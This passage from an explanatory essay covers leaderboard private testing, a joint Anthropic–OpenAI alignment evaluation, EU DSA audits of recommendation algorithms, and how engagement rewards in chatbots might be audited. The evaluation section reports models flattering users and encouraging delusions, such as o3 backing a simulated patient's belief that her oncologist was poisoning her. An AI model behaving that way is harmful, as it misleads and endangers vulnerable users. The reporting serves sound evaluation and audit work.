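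Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the developers they criticise and believed the site was showing its own models too rarely. They disclose this, and most of their counts don't depend on anyone's judgement. They submitted private versions themselves to measure the benefit, so the practice they describe was evidently possible.

The investigation had some effect before it was published. After Cohere asked about the uneven rates in November 2024, the organisers issued a policy in December that committed them to showing models at a consistent rate. Singh and colleagues think their questions partly prompted it, but report that they continued to see differences. They then asked the organisers to:

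- publish every score, with no option to withdraw it
- limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time
- remove open and proprietary models in equal proportions
- choose contests by which scores are most uncertain
- list every model they remove

The researchers agree that private testing has legitimate uses, since it lets developers try unfinished models without revealing whose they are. Under the first two changes, developers could still test models privately but could no longer hide the versions that lost.

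### Rivals test each other's chatbots

In June and July 2025, weeks after OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4).

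A version of Claude played the user, starting from 250 scenarios, and another judged the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. Each model had about 1,000 conversations of 32 messages and 250 longer ones. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, and all six sometimes encouraged users who appeared to have delusions. In one conversation, o3, which the test had instructed to emphasise empathy, supported a simulated cancer patient's growing belief that her oncologist was poisoning her, and never suggested that she might need psychiatric help.

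This behaviour was most common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. It usually developed gradually, in a way that a test grading only the first reply would have missed. A model would first question the user's belief and suggest seeking help, then become encouraging after the user had ignored the suggestion for a few turns.

Anthropic had an interest in finding faults in a competitor, and used its own model as the judge. But it also reported that its own best model was among the worst on delusions, which makes the finding more believable. The scores can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users encounter the problem, because they depend on which scenarios Anthropic chose, and the researchers say their absolute values are not meaningful.

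Each company could use the other's models only through the interface sold to software developers, with some safety filters relaxed, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT or the Claude app. Neither could examine how the other had trained its models, so the tests could show that GPT-4.1 was sycophantic but not whether users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, paid annotators or example answers had caused this.

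Both companies reported improvements when they published in August. OpenAI (2025) said GPT-5, released since the tests, was substantially less sycophantic. Anthropic reported moderate progress in Claude Opus 4.1 and said it had changed its standing instructions to reduce sycophancy. These were the companies' own assessments. Both were already working on sycophancy, so the exercise may not have caused any of the changes. Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of their testing because they take a lot of coordination. They suggest publishing the tests so others can run them, although developers could then train on them.

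### Formal audits of recommendation algorithms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of the largest platforms and, in principle, gives the auditors much better access. Nineteen services published their first audit reports in late 2024. Among other things, the auditors had to check whether each platform explained the main factors behind its recommendations, let users change them, and offered a feed that did not rely on profiling.

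*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compared four of these reports, and *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared the auditors' methods across a wider group. The auditors' work varied greatly.

| Service and auditor | What the auditor reported on users' control over recommendations |
|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Compared recommendations before and after changing a setting |
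| Pinterest (EY) | Read documents and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main factors |
| Snapchat (EY) | Checked that the company had tested and approved a sample of its systems under its own rules |
| Facebook (EY) | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach |
| TikTok (KPMG) | Could not get enough evidence on changes to the algorithm during the year |
| X (FTI Consulting) | Could not carry out planned tests for lack of resources |

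Chapman considers the YouTube check the most robust, because EY looked at what the algorithm did after a user changed a setting. But EY reported only that the user's choice influenced the results, and Solarova and colleagues point out that the report does not measure the size of the effect. EY's statement would be true even if switching off personalisation changed one recommendation in twenty.

They also observe that YouTube passed based on claims without statistics, while TikTok failed where its auditor admitted it lacked evidence. This could encourage auditors to keep quiet about what they can't establish. But this is only one case, and a negative conclusion is a reasonable response to missing evidence. It is more worrying that the other auditors didn't apply the same standard.

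Much of what the auditors accepted came from the companies. In Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), Google is responsible for interpreting the law and setting the benchmarks YouTube has to meet. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that Facebook's contract with EY excluded opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel read most of the reports and found no place where EY told Facebook that its interpretation was inadequate.

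His best example is the feed without profiling. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook's version did not stay switched on, so users who wanted it had to keep choosing it. EY did not mention the problem, probably because nobody had written down that the choice had to last.

The auditors also limited their conclusions about algorithms. In the YouTube report, EY declined to give "any form of assurance" on the algorithms' design, operation and monitoring. Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. An auditor can confirm that a switch exists and works without vouching for everything the algorithm does, but the Act also requires platforms to assess whether their algorithms put users at risk, and such an assessment is hard to judge without an opinion on how the algorithms operate.

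Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create simulated users, have them behave in specified ways and record what the platform recommends. They cite a study that shows why auditors shouldn't just trust the platform's explanations. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never posted a comment. Simulated users would expose such errors cheaply, but an auditor would still need real people, as in the Twitter study, to learn whether users wanted the videos.

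The critics worked from published versions of the reports, which omit confidential material, so the auditors may have tested more than the critics could see. Zornetta (2026), who examined all nineteen reports, also found significant problems in how auditors verified what platforms disclose. The reports still revealed some useful facts about the companies' own standards. Facebook, for example, defines a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours.

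### X replaces its auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was tougher than the rest. Its team included machine-learning specialists, and it checked some of X's statements itself. According to X's *Independent Audit* (2024), the company said that its tool for reporting illegal content was available only in the EU, but FTI tested the tool and found that it worked worldwide. The wider availability did not break the rules.

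FTI was also the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on how a platform had assessed and reduced risks to society. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that FTI found basic gaps in how X had examined the effects of its recommendation algorithm, moderation and advertising. X claimed to have assessed the risks from its use of data but could not produce the assessment.

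Milli and colleagues had studied X when it was still called Twitter. Without the company's help, they measured how an earlier version of its algorithm changed people's feeds. FTI, which had a legal right to X's data, mainly established that X had not properly investigated the question. That finding is important for holding X to account, but users can learn little about the algorithm from it.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these risks. It argued that the law was uncertain and that the European Commission, which was already investigating the company, might reach a different view. For the second round, X hired BDO, which withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. An industry group to which BDO, EY, KPMG and Deloitte belong advises auditors to do this because the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects auditors also fear legal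 trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them.

Changing auditors is not suspicious in itself, and some other EU audit rules require it periodically to protect independence. X's reasons for the change are unknown, but it rejected a critical report and then received one that gave no opinion on the same questions. Brundage and colleagues' proposal to have a public body choose the auditor would have prevented this.

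The switch also affects how to read the second year's results. Gjorgjiev (2026), writing for KPMG, which audits several platforms, reports the share of each type of opinion on individual obligations.

| Opinion | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

These results may be less good than they look. Each column adds up to 100%, so the figures apparently leave out obligations on which auditors gave no opinion. If one auditor calls a platform's risk assessment inadequate and the next gives no opinion, the share of negative opinions falls even though the platform has changed nothing.

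The overall verdicts are misleading in the opposite direction, because a single failed obligation is enough for a negative opinion. In the second year, 19 of 21 services received one. Google objects in its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) that it complied with 94% of the obligations its auditor examined. More than 60 obligations applied to YouTube in its first audit, and a service with an independent 94% chance of meeting each of 60 would meet them all only about 2% of the time. Google is right that the overall verdict is not very informative, but neither is a 94% pass rate if the remaining 6% includes the obligations that protect users most. It is more useful to know which obligations a service failed and by how much.

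Scrutiny of platforms' reliance on engagement has instead come from the European Commission. KPMG had withheld its opinion on TikTok's risk assessment because of the Commission's investigation. The Commission fined X in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, and later reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke EU law. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*. A regulator can demand changes that an auditor can only recommend, but it investigates few companies and takes years.

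### The rewards that none of them saw

None of these examiners saw which clicks a chatbot company had turned into rewards or how much weight it had given them. Each case can substitute for part of an audit that would examine this.

An audit of a chatbot could use the Twitter study's method of comparing what a signal promotes with what people say they want. It would not need many participants, since detecting a gap of 0.18 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 480 independent ratings of each version, or somewhat more if each person rates several answers. The comparison group would be harder to get. Twitter offered a feed without engagement ranking, but chatbot companies don't generally offer the same model trained without thumbs ratings.

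Researchers could train an open model with and without a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, much as Singh and colleagues varied the share of Arena data. This would show what effects such a reward can have, but not what effects it had in ChatGPT or Claude, where the users, the other rewards and the weights are different. Researchers could then use tests like Anthropic's to find out whether a released chatbot has the fault they expect from the experiment, though the tests wouldn't show what caused it.

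Auditors under the Digital Services Act had access that could have let them establish the cause, but the first reports show that such access is of limited use without a specific question. If EY or KPMG had been told to find out whether engagement ranking gave people more of what they wanted, they could have repeated the Twitter study on a random sample of all users, including those who would never install a researcher's browser extension. For a chatbot, the equivalent instruction would be to train a version without the usage reward and have people review both versions without knowing which is which.
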